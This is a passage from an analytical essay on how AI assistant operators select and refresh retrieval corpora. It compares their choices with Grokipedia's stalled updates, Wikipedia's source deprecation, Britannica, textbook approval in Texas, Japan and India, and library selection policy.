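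The researchers then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grokipedia had approved 12 edits on April 24 and none since. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, in case articles were changing without a visible record. The text of every page was unchanged.

By August 5, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review. On the pages examined, about 216 new ones arrived each week, or only about 3,200 since the halt in late April. If both figures are right, most of the backlog built up before the halt, when the system appeared to be working quickly but was already leaving many suggestions unanswered.

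The public edit log had problems too. A mass rewrite in March apparently removed the passages that many earlier suggestions referred to, and suggestions once listed as approved then appeared in the log as rejected. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits changed to "rejected", although the article seemed to include them. The log would have misled anyone using it to judge whether an article was current.

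Other AI systems also draw on Grokipedia. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* counted about 356,200 citations of it in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. That analysis dates from March 2026, before the halt, so it doesn't measure how many outdated answers followed. An assistant that relied on the site would have had no simple way to detect the halt. A crawler that visited in July would have found working pages, and if its operator recorded the date of the visit as the date of the article, April's text would have looked new.

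Updates have since resumed after a halt of about five months. On September 30, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported from Turkey that Grok was again checking some articles and processing users' suggestions. A day later, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a redesigned version with a list of the latest edits on its home page. Resuming reviews doesn't immediately bring every article up to date, and an assistant that stored a copy during the halt will keep the old text until it fetches the page again.

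Frequent updates don't guarantee accuracy. On January 31, while the system was still updating quickly, Grok suggested adding a claim to the article on Elon Musk that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the batch of files released the day before mentioned him several times.

### Keeping a corpus current

Expiry dates suit documents that will stop applying on a known date, such as a page of tax rates for one year. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that large models use such dates well. The operator must decide whether to keep a page that expires before a replacement appears. Removing it stops the assistant from answering a question that the page may still answer correctly, but keeping it may lead users to act on a rule that has lapsed. A benefits office and a hospital pharmacy could reasonably choose differently.

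Most guidance has no known end date, so an operator can link each old version to the one that replaces it. The retriever can then return the new version for questions about today and the old one for questions about the past. This works well when an organisation replaces its own document, but an operator who links documents from different organisations is taking a side. An English clinic might treat the Cass Review as having replaced WPATH's standards on puberty blockers, but WPATH would disagree, and an operator who records that link decides the question for its users.

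Scheduled review catches changes that nobody announced. Its cost depends on how often it happens, and the rate for systematic reviews gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If half of them go out of date in 5.5 years and the rate is steady, the share that is out of date after *t* years is

$$1-2^{-t/5.5}$$

Suppose an operator has 10,000 such documents and replaces every outdated one it finds at each check. On average, about 6% of the collection will be out of date if the operator checks it every year, and about 26% if it checks every five years. Yearly checks mean checking 10,000 documents a year, compared with an average of 2,000 a year for checks every five years. Both percentages are probably too low, because Shojania and colleagues found that some systematic reviews are already out of date when they are published.

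Few operators can check everything yearly, so they have to set priorities. Checking the most-used pages first helps the most people, but leaves people with rare diseases and other small groups of users with the oldest information. Software can help by looking for changed pages, but it can't always reach them. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the 87 official medical pages behind their benchmark, 48 blocked their software or were unavailable.

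Deleting outdated sources, which librarians call weeding, is the most certain method, since a model can't retrieve a deleted passage. It works best for duplicates and instructions that no longer apply. If a paper has been retracted, the operator can delete it but keep the retraction notice, so that the assistant can warn anyone who asks about the paper. Deleting a text with dated vocabulary would also discard its sound evidence, so adding a note that explains the terms does less damage. Deleting a page without adding its replacement can also backfire, because the model may fall back on what it learned in training, which may be even older.

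These methods don't settle how quickly an operator should update the corpus when a source changes. With fast updates, a new drug warning reaches the corpus within hours, but so does a political change to a government page. An operator that waited three months before accepting any new government page would have kept the CDC's accurate statement on vaccines and autism into February 2026. The same delay would also keep an assistant recommending a drug for three months after regulators discovered that it was dangerous.

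The operator can accept some changes faster than others by asking, as Rudner did, how bad each mistake would be. It could accept retractions and safety warnings immediately, because wrongly avoiding a drug for a week usually does less harm than wrongly taking it. Reversals of long-standing advice could wait for a human reviewer. However, the CDC's new page cast doubt on vaccines, so an automatic rule could have mistaken it for a safety warning and accepted it immediately.

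Waiting to update a corpus also favours the agency's earlier advice. In January 2026, an assistant relying on a slowly updated corpus would still have told American men that two drinks a day was the limit. The liver specialists who objected to the change might have welcomed that. But the old limit also came from a government, and keeping it gives an earlier administration's judgment priority over the current one's.

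## How do encyclopedias make the same choices?

Encyclopedia editors had to decide which sources to trust and when to replace old text long before AI assistants existed. Wikipedia's volunteers make these decisions in public and archive their discussions. Encyclopaedia Britannica's staff made them privately, mostly by choosing which experts to commission. Soviet editors followed the Communist Party. Grokipedia leaves most of these decisions to a language model.

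### Wikipedia's rules for sources

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are sure something else is true. An earlier wording of the rule was "verifiability, not truth". Like faithfulness in an assistant, this standard doesn't catch errors in the source. Wikipedia, though, places the burden of proof on the person who adds a disputed claim, who has to supply a citation that directly supports it. Anyone else may delete a claim that lacks one.

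Reliability depends on the claim as well as the publisher. A good newspaper is a good enough source for an election result but not for a medical claim, and a surprising claim needs several high-quality sources. According to Wikipedia's list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors are least strict about sourcing for mundane details and strictest for statements about medicine or living people. This fits Rudner's argument, because mistakes in such statements can do serious harm.

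Editors also must not reject a reliable source just because it is expensive or hard to find. A volunteer can go to a library or ask someone with a subscription, but an assistant's crawler stops at a paywall.

Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy aimed for text on which "both supporters and opponents can agree". Editors now follow the rule of due weight and cover each significant view roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Public opinion and the editors' own opinions don't affect this weighting. Editors can leave out the view of a tiny minority, except in an article about that view.

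Wikipedia's due weight policy gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. If editors reject five newspapers that share a view, Wikipedia loses their reporting and also gives the view less space, because it is less prominent among the sources that remain.

### The list of sources and its ratings

Editors kept having the same arguments about the same publications, so in 2018 they began summarising the results in a public list. Each entry has a rating, a short explanation and links to the discussions behind it. These examples come from a July 2022 copy, except for the Daily Mail, whose rating dates from 2017.

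| Rating | What editors may do with the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Use it within its area of expertise | Associated Press |
| No consensus | Judge each use separately | AllSides |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it about a living person | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | Use it only in rare cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about itself | Daily Mail |
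| Blacklisted | Nothing without special permission, because the software blocks links | City-Data |

Lai and colleagues built their benchmark using political ratings from the company AllSides. Some Wikipedia editors consider those ratings accurate, while others object that they depend partly on users' opinions.

A source normally gets onto the list after two significant discussions or one formal one, and a discussion can count as significant with only two participants. The list leaves out sources that nobody has questioned, including some of the best, so it isn't a directory of approved publications.

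Editors can split a rating by subject or date. They rate the technology site CNET as reliable before October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, and as unreliable from November 2022, when CNET began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They have no consensus on the period in between. Editors could use a split rating to separate the CDC's older pages on autism from the page that was changed.

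### How editors deprecate a source

An editor who wants a source deprecated opens a request for comment, a formal public discussion open to anyone. One or more editors later close it with a written summary of the consensus. The closers are supposed to weigh the arguments, since the discussion is not a vote, as The Outline's *Wikipedia's ban of the Daily Mail didn't really happen* explains. This gives them some power of their own.

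According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, a bot usually removes links to a deprecated source if they were added by unregistered users or accounts less than seven days old. Other editors usually see a warning when they try to cite the source, but they can dismiss it and save the citation. Blacklisting is a separate measure, used mainly against spam.

### The Daily Mail decision

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first source that Wikipedia deprecated. Editors had been arguing about it since early 2015, and in January 2017 one of them opened a request for comment. Supporters of a ban said it had a reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication".

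Opponents argued that the Mail was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. They also objected that "singling out one source" left other poor ones in use, as AFP's *Wikipedia editors ban 'unreliable' Daily Mail as source* (2017) reported. One participant quoted by Nieman Lab suggested a warning message as an alternative for those who did not want a blacklist.

Administrators, who are editors with extra powers, closed the discussion on 8 February 2017. According to TheJournal.ie, they found a consensus that the Mail was "generally unreliable" and that editors should generally not cite it, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". They also called for a warning filter. BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* shows their written replies to objections. They accepted that the paper might once have been more reliable, but expected this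 to matter very rarely. They said other poor sources were outside the scope of the discussion and that editors could deal with them later.

The *Daily Mail* replied that in 2014 it had stopped its own journalists from relying on Wikipedia as a sole source. *The Times*, quoted by Press Gazette, suspected that Wikipedia's editors cared less about accuracy than about their "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". Will Oremus of *Slate* mostly approved of the ban, but warned that it treats credibility as all or nothing when it is a matter of degree. TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) collected these reactions in *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia*, written for The Signpost, the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper.

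The Mail also complained that only 53 editors and five administrators, out of 30 million, had supported the ban. The 30 million figure is misleading because it includes every account ever registered, and most of those people don't edit. But it is fair to worry that a few dozen volunteers set a rule for one of the most-visited websites in the world.

Making the decision in public also had a drawback. According to TeeVeeed and colleagues, the editor who opened the discussion said that people from the Mail had twice visited a member of his family uninvited. An engineer who removes a newspaper from an assistant's corpus faces little risk of such visits, because outsiders rarely find out who did it.

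Wikipedia had about 10,000 links to the Mail at the time. Editors began replacing them one by one, and where the Mail was the only source for a claim, they had to decide whether to believe it. Opponents challenged the Mail decision in 2019 and lost. By late 2021, editors had deprecated more than 40 sources, often borrowing its wording.

Deprecation seems to have a real effect. Baigutanova and colleagues found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) that the median lifespan of a citation fell by over two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. Deleting a source from an assistant's corpus takes effect immediately, and no editor judges whether a particular article deserves an exception.

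### Is Wikipedia biased to the left?

Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, left in 2002 and became one of its best-known critics. He argues that it has abandoned its original idea of neutrality and now presents an establishment, left-leaning view as fact. In 2025 he proposed reforms that included abolishing source blacklists and allowing competing articles on the same subject.

*A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Elon Musk and Republican lawmakers accuse Wikipedia of a left-wing, "academic" bias. In October 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, to ask about ideological bias. He objected to Wikipedia's source ratings, in which editors rate CNN as generally reliable and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science.

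*How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, a Pirate Wires article, gives an example from the 2024 presidential campaign. On July 24, Wikipedia's list of White House "czars" included Kamala Harris as border czar. The next day, her name was gone. Some editors said somebody had added it only the day before, perhaps for political reasons. The argument depended on which reliable sources had used the title, so the outlets that editors trust strongly influenced the result.

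The critics' best argument is that the system is partly circular. Wikipedia counts a publication as questionable if other sources widely consider its views extremist or promotional. If the trusted outlets lean left, their leaning affects which other outlets seem extreme, and Wikipedia's due weight rule then carries that leaning into the articles.

Defenders reply that editors judge accuracy and do not exclude a source for being biased. Editors have also deprecated outlets on the left, including CounterPunch, The Grayzone and Occupy Democrats, the last on the same day as the right-wing Breitbart News, 25 September 2018. The list could include more conservative outlets because more of them publish false stories. But somebody has to judge which stories are false, and the critics don't trust Wikipedia's editors to do it.

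Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu's *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica, measuring slant by the use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Wikipedia's articles leaned modestly further towards the Democrats. The gap in bias was smaller in articles that editors had revised many times. Because Wikipedia's articles were longer, the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias per word.

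*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to judge the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated Wikipedia's articles as biased 29.7% of the time and Grokipedia's 39% of the time, and the bias they found was more often for the politician than against. Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia particularly favoured those on the economic right.

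The percentages mean little, because DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The ranking is more convincing, since all four models, including the Grok model behind Grokipedia, rated it more biased than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, but when they removed this definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. That test can't rule out that the models rate Wikipedia's style as neutral because they were trained on so much of it.

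These studies suggest the critics are right about the direction of the slant, but they don't show that the source list causes it. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately young, white, Western and male, and what they choose to write about could produce a slant even if the source list were perfect.

### Britannica's experts

Encyclopaedia Britannica first appeared in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771. By the late nineteenth century its staff editors planned the subjects, commissioned an expert to write each major article, and edited the result. Most of the longer articles carried the author's initials. In 1926 Sigmund Freud contributed an article on psychoanalysis and Harry Houdini one on conjuring.

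With this method, the choice of author largely determines which view readers get, but readers can find out whose view it is. William Robertson Smith wrote in Britannica's 1875 volume that several authors had compiled the early books of the Bible over centuries. The Free Church of Scotland could identify him as the writer, and it tried him for heresy. It removed him from his professorship in 1881, and Britannica then made him one of its editors.

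An expert's authority can also make a slanted account look settled. Walter Lynwood Fleming, a history professor who specialised in the post-Civil War South, wrote the article on the Ku Klux Klan for Britannica's eleventh edition (1910–11). He described the Klan sympathetically, as protecting white Southerners and restoring order. Requiring qualified authors would not have kept the article out, because many leading American historians then held similar views.

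Britannica originally updated its articles by publishing a new edition, sometimes decades after the last. In the 1930s it began to revise part of the text for each year's printing, but Harvey Einbinder's *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964) identified hundreds of articles that had stayed largely unchanged for half a century. Britannica stopped printing in 2012, and its staff now revise the articles online.

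Expert authorship improved accuracy less than one might expect. In 2005, *Nature* asked specialists to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Britannica without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Britannica disputed the method, and the comparison covered only science, where editors have less to disagree about than in politics.

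### Stalin's police chief and the Bering Sea

The Great Soviet Encyclopedia also employed experts, but the state made the final decisions about its content. The fifth volume of its second edition, published in 1950, included an admiring article on Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police. Beria lost the struggle for power after Stalin's death, and the new leaders had him arrested in June 1953 and shot that December.

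In early 1954, subscribers received new pages and a letter recommending that they cut out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait with scissors or a razor blade, leaving a strip by the spine to paste the new ones onto. The letter did not mention Beria. The new pages filled the space with longer entries on neighbouring subjects, including the Bering Sea and an eighteenth-century courtier named Bergholz.

The old article on Beria was propaganda, so there were good reasons to replace it. A correction would have explained what he had done and what the old article had left out. But readers with the new pages found nothing about him, neither his crimes nor the regime's earlier praise.

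The publisher needed thousands of subscribers to cut out the old pages, which left a strip of paper by the spine, and some foreign libraries kept both versions. An operator can delete a page from an assistant's index with one command, as GDS can for GOV.UK Chat, and leave no such trace.

### Grokipedia and the politicians

Musk presented Grokipedia as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, which the licence permits, and changed or expanded many of them. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

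In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians, using 1,162 biographies in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. They split each biography into sentences and used a classifier, a model trained on political text, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

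In the February set, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans and 53% of the Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans. It was close to zero for Democrats because the sentences in their Grokipedia biographies scored higher both for supporting conservatives and for supporting liberals, and the two increases cancelled out.

To find out why the parties differed, the researchers used November's biographies of 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress. They compared each one's lean with a score based on the politician's votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The lean rose by 0.210 per point on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as steeply. The difference between the two encyclopedias is roughly

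$$\text{shift to the right}=0.067+0.227\times\text{voting score}$$

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30, so Grokipedia tends to move politicians more liberal than that to the left and everyone else, including moderate Democrats, to the right.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. The stretching is clear, but their formula also adds a constant shift of 0.067 to the right. A Republican at +0.6 therefore moves 0.20 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.6 moves only 0.07 to the left. So Grokipedia does not treat the two sides symmetrically, at least as this classifier measures it.

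The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Grokipedia's sentence about the law also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate." The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. The researchers see this as framing. "Pro-life" is the term that DeWine's side prefers, but the description is accurate, and an opponent of the law could have written it.

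Longer articles have more room for such descriptions, but the ratio between the two slopes stayed near two among the pairs of articles closest in length. The ratio also held after Grokipedia was apparently partly rewritten in March, before the site's updates stopped for about five months.

The researchers also tested whether Grokipedia favoured Musk's political allies. Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races. The two groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers could have missed moderate favouritism.

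An earlier study, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tended to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Its entries on Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, two politicians on the left, gave more prominence to alleged controversies than Wikipedia's did. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked closely at those two entries because they differed so much from Wikipedia's versions, so they aren't typical.

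### What Bill Adair found in his own biography

Grokipedia has two articles about Bill Adair, the journalist who created PolitiFact. One combines his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair reviewed the other in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) and found 32 errors in 5,600 words, about one every 175 words. The page carried a label saying that Grok had checked the facts. Only seven of the errors were hallucinations, details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. The Grokipedia article also explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

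Wikipedia's article about Adair had 700 words and no errors, but he found that it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little emphasis to more important ones, and had no criticism of his work. He credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure online sources and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks, and he thinks AI could help balance articles that need it. Adair could check his own biography better than most people could, but one biography can't establish an error rate for the whole site.

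### Encyclopedias and assistants compared

| | Wikipedia | Britannica | A typical assistant's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Volunteers, in open discussion | Staff editors and the experts they commission | The operator, along with publishers and ranking software |
| Published reasons | Yes, for each disputed source | Seldom | Sometimes for general rules, rarely for one source |
| Who can object | Anyone, and the objection stays on record | Readers can write to the editors | Users can send feedback, usually in private |
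| How errors are corrected | Anyone can edit, and old versions stay visible | Staff revise the article | The publisher corrects the document or the operator removes it |
| Visible disagreement | In the article, its discussion page and its history | If the author describes it | If the retriever finds it and the model reports it |

The table overstates Wikipedia's transparency in one respect. Wikipedia's discussions are public, but most participants use pseudonyms, so readers can see an argument without knowing who made it or what interest they had. A Britannica author's initials were more informative than a pseudonym. Grokipedia publishes readers' suggestions and Grok's decisions on them, but Adair considers it less transparent than Wikipedia, which documents every change.

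Even Wikipedia's founder has to persuade other editors to accept his changes. In November 2025 Wales objected that the article "Gaza genocide" stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. He proposed that it begin by saying that governments, aid groups and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Wilmot reports that editors who had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence were furious, and one told Wales to "show your homework". An operator's chief executive could order a similar change to an assistant in an afternoon, and users might never learn of it.

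An operator who used Wikipedia's list as a filter would adopt its ratings without the judgment editors use in applying them. Editors can use a poor source for an uncontroversial fact about itself or reject a good one outside its expertise, whereas a filter treats every claim from a source alike. The filter also wouldn't ensure due weight, which editors judge against the whole range of sources when they write an article. An assistant's model receives only the passages retrieved for one question.

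The comparison with encyclopedias also fails because an encyclopedia gives everyone the same article, while an assistant writes a new answer each time. Someone who finds an error in Wikipedia can point to the sentence, and one correction fixes it for every later reader. Koch and Posztos could measure Grokipedia's slant because the text of its biographies stayed the same long enough to compare. To study how an assistant describes the same 1,614 politicians, they would have to ask about each one many times, in different words and from different accounts, and even then they could only estimate what other users had read.

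## How do textbook boards and libraries make the same choices?

Textbook boards and librarians mostly choose among books that other people have written. This is closer to what an operator does when it builds a corpus than the work of encyclopedia editors, who write or commission the text their readers see. Many boards and libraries also follow written rules for choosing books and have a formal procedure for handling objections.

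### How Texas approves a textbook

Texas has an elected, 15-member State Board of Education. The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) divides the approval of school materials into 58 steps, shared among the board, the agency's staff, reviewers, publishers and the public.

Before those steps begin, the board adopts standards that list what pupils must learn in each grade. In June 2026 it voted 9–5 for new social studies standards up to grade 8, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting*. Supporters said the standards would strengthen civic literacy, while opponents objected to how they represented history. High school standards followed in September.

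Much of the selection happens when a board sets standards, because publishers write their books to fit them. Texas's high school standards require pupils to learn that "radical Islam" motivated the 9/11 attacks, and they present early Islam through Muhammad's military campaigns and slavery. The board did not restore an earlier requirement to teach Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy. Edison (2026) reported in *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* that at least three of the board's own appointed experts cautioned against the passage on early Islam. One of them, the philosopher Robert Koons, told the board that most nonreligious scholars consider the source of the passage's claims "not very reliable". The Republican majority approved the passage with minor changes.

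Next, agency staff draft a rubric for scoring books. They test it with focus groups, publish it for comment, revise it and send it to the board for a vote. Publishers then submit their materials. If there are too many to review, the agency proposes an order of priority, and the board can add titles by majority vote.

Reviewers apply to the Texas Education Agency, which rates them, but board members can change the rankings and veto applicants. Once appointed, reviewers are not allowed to communicate with the publishers. They check each book against the standards, the rubric and the law, and look for factual errors. The public can read the materials online, send comments and speak at a hearing. Publishers must agree to correct every factual error as a condition of approval, though they can contest a reported error with evidence, according to the agency.

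Publishers can also appeal part of their score, and those that covered at least 75% of the required standards can add what was missing. The board then votes to approve the material, propose its rejection or take no action. A publisher facing rejection gets a "cure period" to fix the problems before a final vote.

The hearings can change which materials the board approves. In November 2026 the state's education commissioner recommended none of the fine arts materials, but the board approved two sets after music teachers testified that they needed them, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026).

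School districts may buy other books, but the state pays them an extra $40 per student for using approved ones, as Teach the Vote's *SBOE initially approves new instructional materials process under HB 1605* explains. This gives a district with thousands of students a strong incentive to choose approved books.

The whole process takes years. These dates for social studies come from a Texas State Board of Education plan (2024), the reported votes, and the Texas Education Agency's *Superintendent Updates* (2026).

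| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Board begins revising the standards | April 2025 |
| Board adopts the standards | June and September 2026 |
| Board votes on the rubric | April 2027 |
| Reviewers assess the books | May to August 2029 |
| Board votes on the books | November 2029 |
| Kindergarten to grade 5 start using the new standards | Autumn 2030 |
| High schools start using them | Autumn 2033 |

The first ninth-graders to study the new high school standards are now in second grade, and control of the board that wrote the standards is already changing. Democrats won an 8–7 majority in November 2026, Hovland (2026) reported in *Democrats Take Majority on Texas State Board of Education*. They take control in January, before the board has approved any books for the new standards. Whether they reopen the standards will depend on who leads the board and how its members agree to work, according to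 Edison (2026) in *Texas Dems could revisit divisive social studies, reading lessons*.

### One textbook, two editions

In January 2020 Dana Goldstein of the New York Times compared nearly 5,000 pages of American history textbooks used in California and Texas. The books had the same titles and publishers and credited the same historians, but the publishers had customised the contents for each state.

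The California editions covered housing discrimination against African Americans in their accounts of suburban growth in the 1950s, as the state requires schools to teach this topic. The Texas editions said that some people left the cities because of congestion or crime, Goldstein told NPR in Texas Public Radio's *Analysis Finds Big Differences In School Textbooks In States With Differing Politics* (2020). D Magazine describes two more differences. A California edition mentioned legal restrictions on the right to bear arms, which the Texas edition of the same book left out. The Texas books mentioned that some critics had disparaged the work of the Harlem Renaissance, a Black cultural movement of the 1920s.

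Some changes came from review panels appointed by the state boards. A Texas panel asked a publisher to clarify how the Great Awakening, a Protestant revival, had influenced the country's founders. In California, a panel wanted the text to identify Levi Strauss, the jeans manufacturer, as a Jewish immigrant. Both requests are examples of informational bias, and neither required the publisher to print anything false.

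The differences don't extend to every subject. Stanford PACS's *What do history textbooks teach teens about climate change?* describes a study of 30 popular history books from the two states that found them surprisingly similar on climate change and the environment. Goldstein was looking for differences, so her examples can't show how much text the editions shared.

An assistant could easily hide this kind of difference by citing a textbook only by title and author. If it drew on the Texas edition, a reader in California might check the California edition and find different text.

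### State screening in Japan

In Japan, private publishers write textbooks and the education ministry screens the manuscripts. The ministry defends screening as a way to make textbooks accurate, politically neutral and of the same standard across the country.

The historian Saburō Ienaga challenged the system in court for 32 years. The ministry rejected his high school history textbook in 1963, partly because officials thought it portrayed Japan's part in the Second World War too negatively. It approved a revised version the next year but demanded about 300 changes. Ienaga sued in 1965, 1967 and 1984, arguing that screening violated freedom of expression and academic freedom.

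One dispute in the third case concerned Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in medical experiments in China. The ministry had told Ienaga to delete his account of it, saying there was not yet enough reliable research. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that this demand was illegal, but it upheld the screening system. Ienaga received 400,000 yen in damages, then about $3,400.

The ministry's reason sounded like an ordinary standard of evidence. But as Rudner argued, how much evidence to demand depends on which mistake seems worse. Officials who worried more about dishonouring the army than about omitting its crimes would have wanted a lot of proof of those crimes.

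The court had earlier held that screening was not censorship, because an author could still sell a rejected manuscript as an ordinary book. Ienaga had done that in 1974. But pupils would have had to know about the book and buy it themselves, and few people look for facts they have never heard of.

### Deletions in India

India's National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) publishes textbooks used in schools across the country. In 2022 it announced cuts to many of them, and the shortened books appeared in 2023. The history book for Class 12, the last year of school, lost a chapter on the courts of the Mughals, the Muslim dynasty that ruled much of India from the sixteenth century. The politics book lost a passage about how Gandhi's pursuit of Hindu-Muslim unity had provoked Hindu extremists. It also lost a reference to the government's ban on the RSS, a Hindu nationalist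 organisation, after Gandhi's assassination. NCERT also removed passages about the 2002 Gujarat riots, in which most of the dead were Muslims.

NCERT said it had cut material that was repeated elsewhere or no longer relevant, to reduce pupils' workload after the pandemic. Its director, Dinesh Prasad Saklani, pointed out that pupils still learned about the Mughals in other years. About 250 historians signed a statement accusing NCERT of a partisan agenda. The governing party, the BJP, has close ties to the RSS, and Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led Gujarat during the riots.

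Workload is a believable reason for dropping a chapter, but it doesn't explain the cuts about Gandhi, which saved pupils a minute or two of reading. NCERT had also left those cuts off its published list of changes. Saklani said this may have been an oversight, but NCERT did not restore the text. Suhas Palshikar and Yogendra Yadav, academics who had been chief advisers for the politics books, asked NCERT to take their names off the books.

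NCERT has since been replacing the whole series. By September 2026 it had released new books for Classes 1 to 9 and was still preparing those for Classes 10 to 12, according to Rediff's *Education Minister Highlights NCERT's Role In Viksit Bharat* (2026).

### Selection and censorship

Librarians also leave books out, and have had to explain why that isn't censorship. *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), by the American librarian Lester Asheim, is the classic attempt. It begins with a reader who can't borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Customs officers may have banned it, a local pressure group may have forced it off the shelves, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in every case, so Asheim had to explain why only the first two are censorship.

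Asheim rejected several easy ways to distinguish librarians from censors. A librarian controls only one building, but in a small town it may be the only source of books. Limited budgets don't explain every refusal, because librarians would refuse some books even if they could afford everything. Librarians and censors also use the same criteria. Both judge an author's sincerity, the quality of the writing and the likely effect on readers, and people tend to find books more sincere and better written when they share the author's views.

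Asheim argued that selectors and censors differ in how they apply these criteria. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and so judges the whole work, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and can condemn it for one passage or for the author's politics. Asheim also counted it as censorship when a librarian avoids a book for fear of complaints, since that fear has nothing to do with the book's merits.

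The weakness of judging by motive is that censors can claim good motives. Asheim knew this and wanted people to check librarians' claims against their actions. One way is to see whether the librarian kept books on the other side of the dispute that have the fault cited for the rejection. If a librarian rejects a book for weak sources but keeps an opposing book with equally weak sources, the sources were probably not the real reason.

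### When only a few passages fit

Asheim wrote about the distinction between selection and censorship for shelves of books, and *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* later applied it to the internet. The distinction is harder to apply to an assistant, because the model may receive only five or ten passages.

Adding a book to a library seldom means removing another, but adding a passage to a top-5 list always displaces one. A reason to keep one passage is therefore also a reason to drop its nearest competitor. The retriever simply selects the passages with the highest scores, so Asheim's distinction between looking for merits and looking for faults has little use at this stage, except as a test of the people who set the weights.

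The advice to keep anything with some value works better when the operator is deciding which documents to admit. Storing another document costs very little, so an operator can't cite a lack of space as a librarian can, although it may have to pay for a licence. But the advice can backfire, because extra passages for one view can crowd out the other, even if every passage deserves to be included.

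Retrieval also breaks Asheim's rule of judging a book as a whole. If a book spends 300 pages refuting an idea, an assistant may base its answer on the one page that states the idea. This resembles quoting out of context, even if everyone involved meant well.

Some good rules require people to look for reasons to reject material. GDS keeps personal data out of GOV.UK Chat, and a medical operator should search its corpus for retracted papers. Both practices would look suspicious under Asheim's test. The test is more useful for cases like America.gov, which stopped answering some political questions within hours of contradicting the president. If its operators did this to avoid trouble, and not because the answers were wrong, Asheim would have called it censorship.

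### Policies, challenges and weeding

The American Library Association advises libraries to put their policy for choosing books in writing before anyone complains. A typical policy states the library's purpose, names who decides, and lists criteria such as accuracy, demand and the range of views already in the collection. The criteria are often vague, but they at least give a librarian and a critic the same standards to argue about.

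Someone who wants a book removed usually talks to a librarian first. If that doesn't settle it, they fill in a form that asks what they object to and whether they have read the whole book. A committee reads the book, compares it with the library's policy and gives a written decision, which the person can appeal to the library's board. The American Library Association recommends leaving the book on the shelf during the review, so that a complaint alone can't remove it. Some American states and school districts now require libraries to take the book off the shelf during the review for certain complaints.

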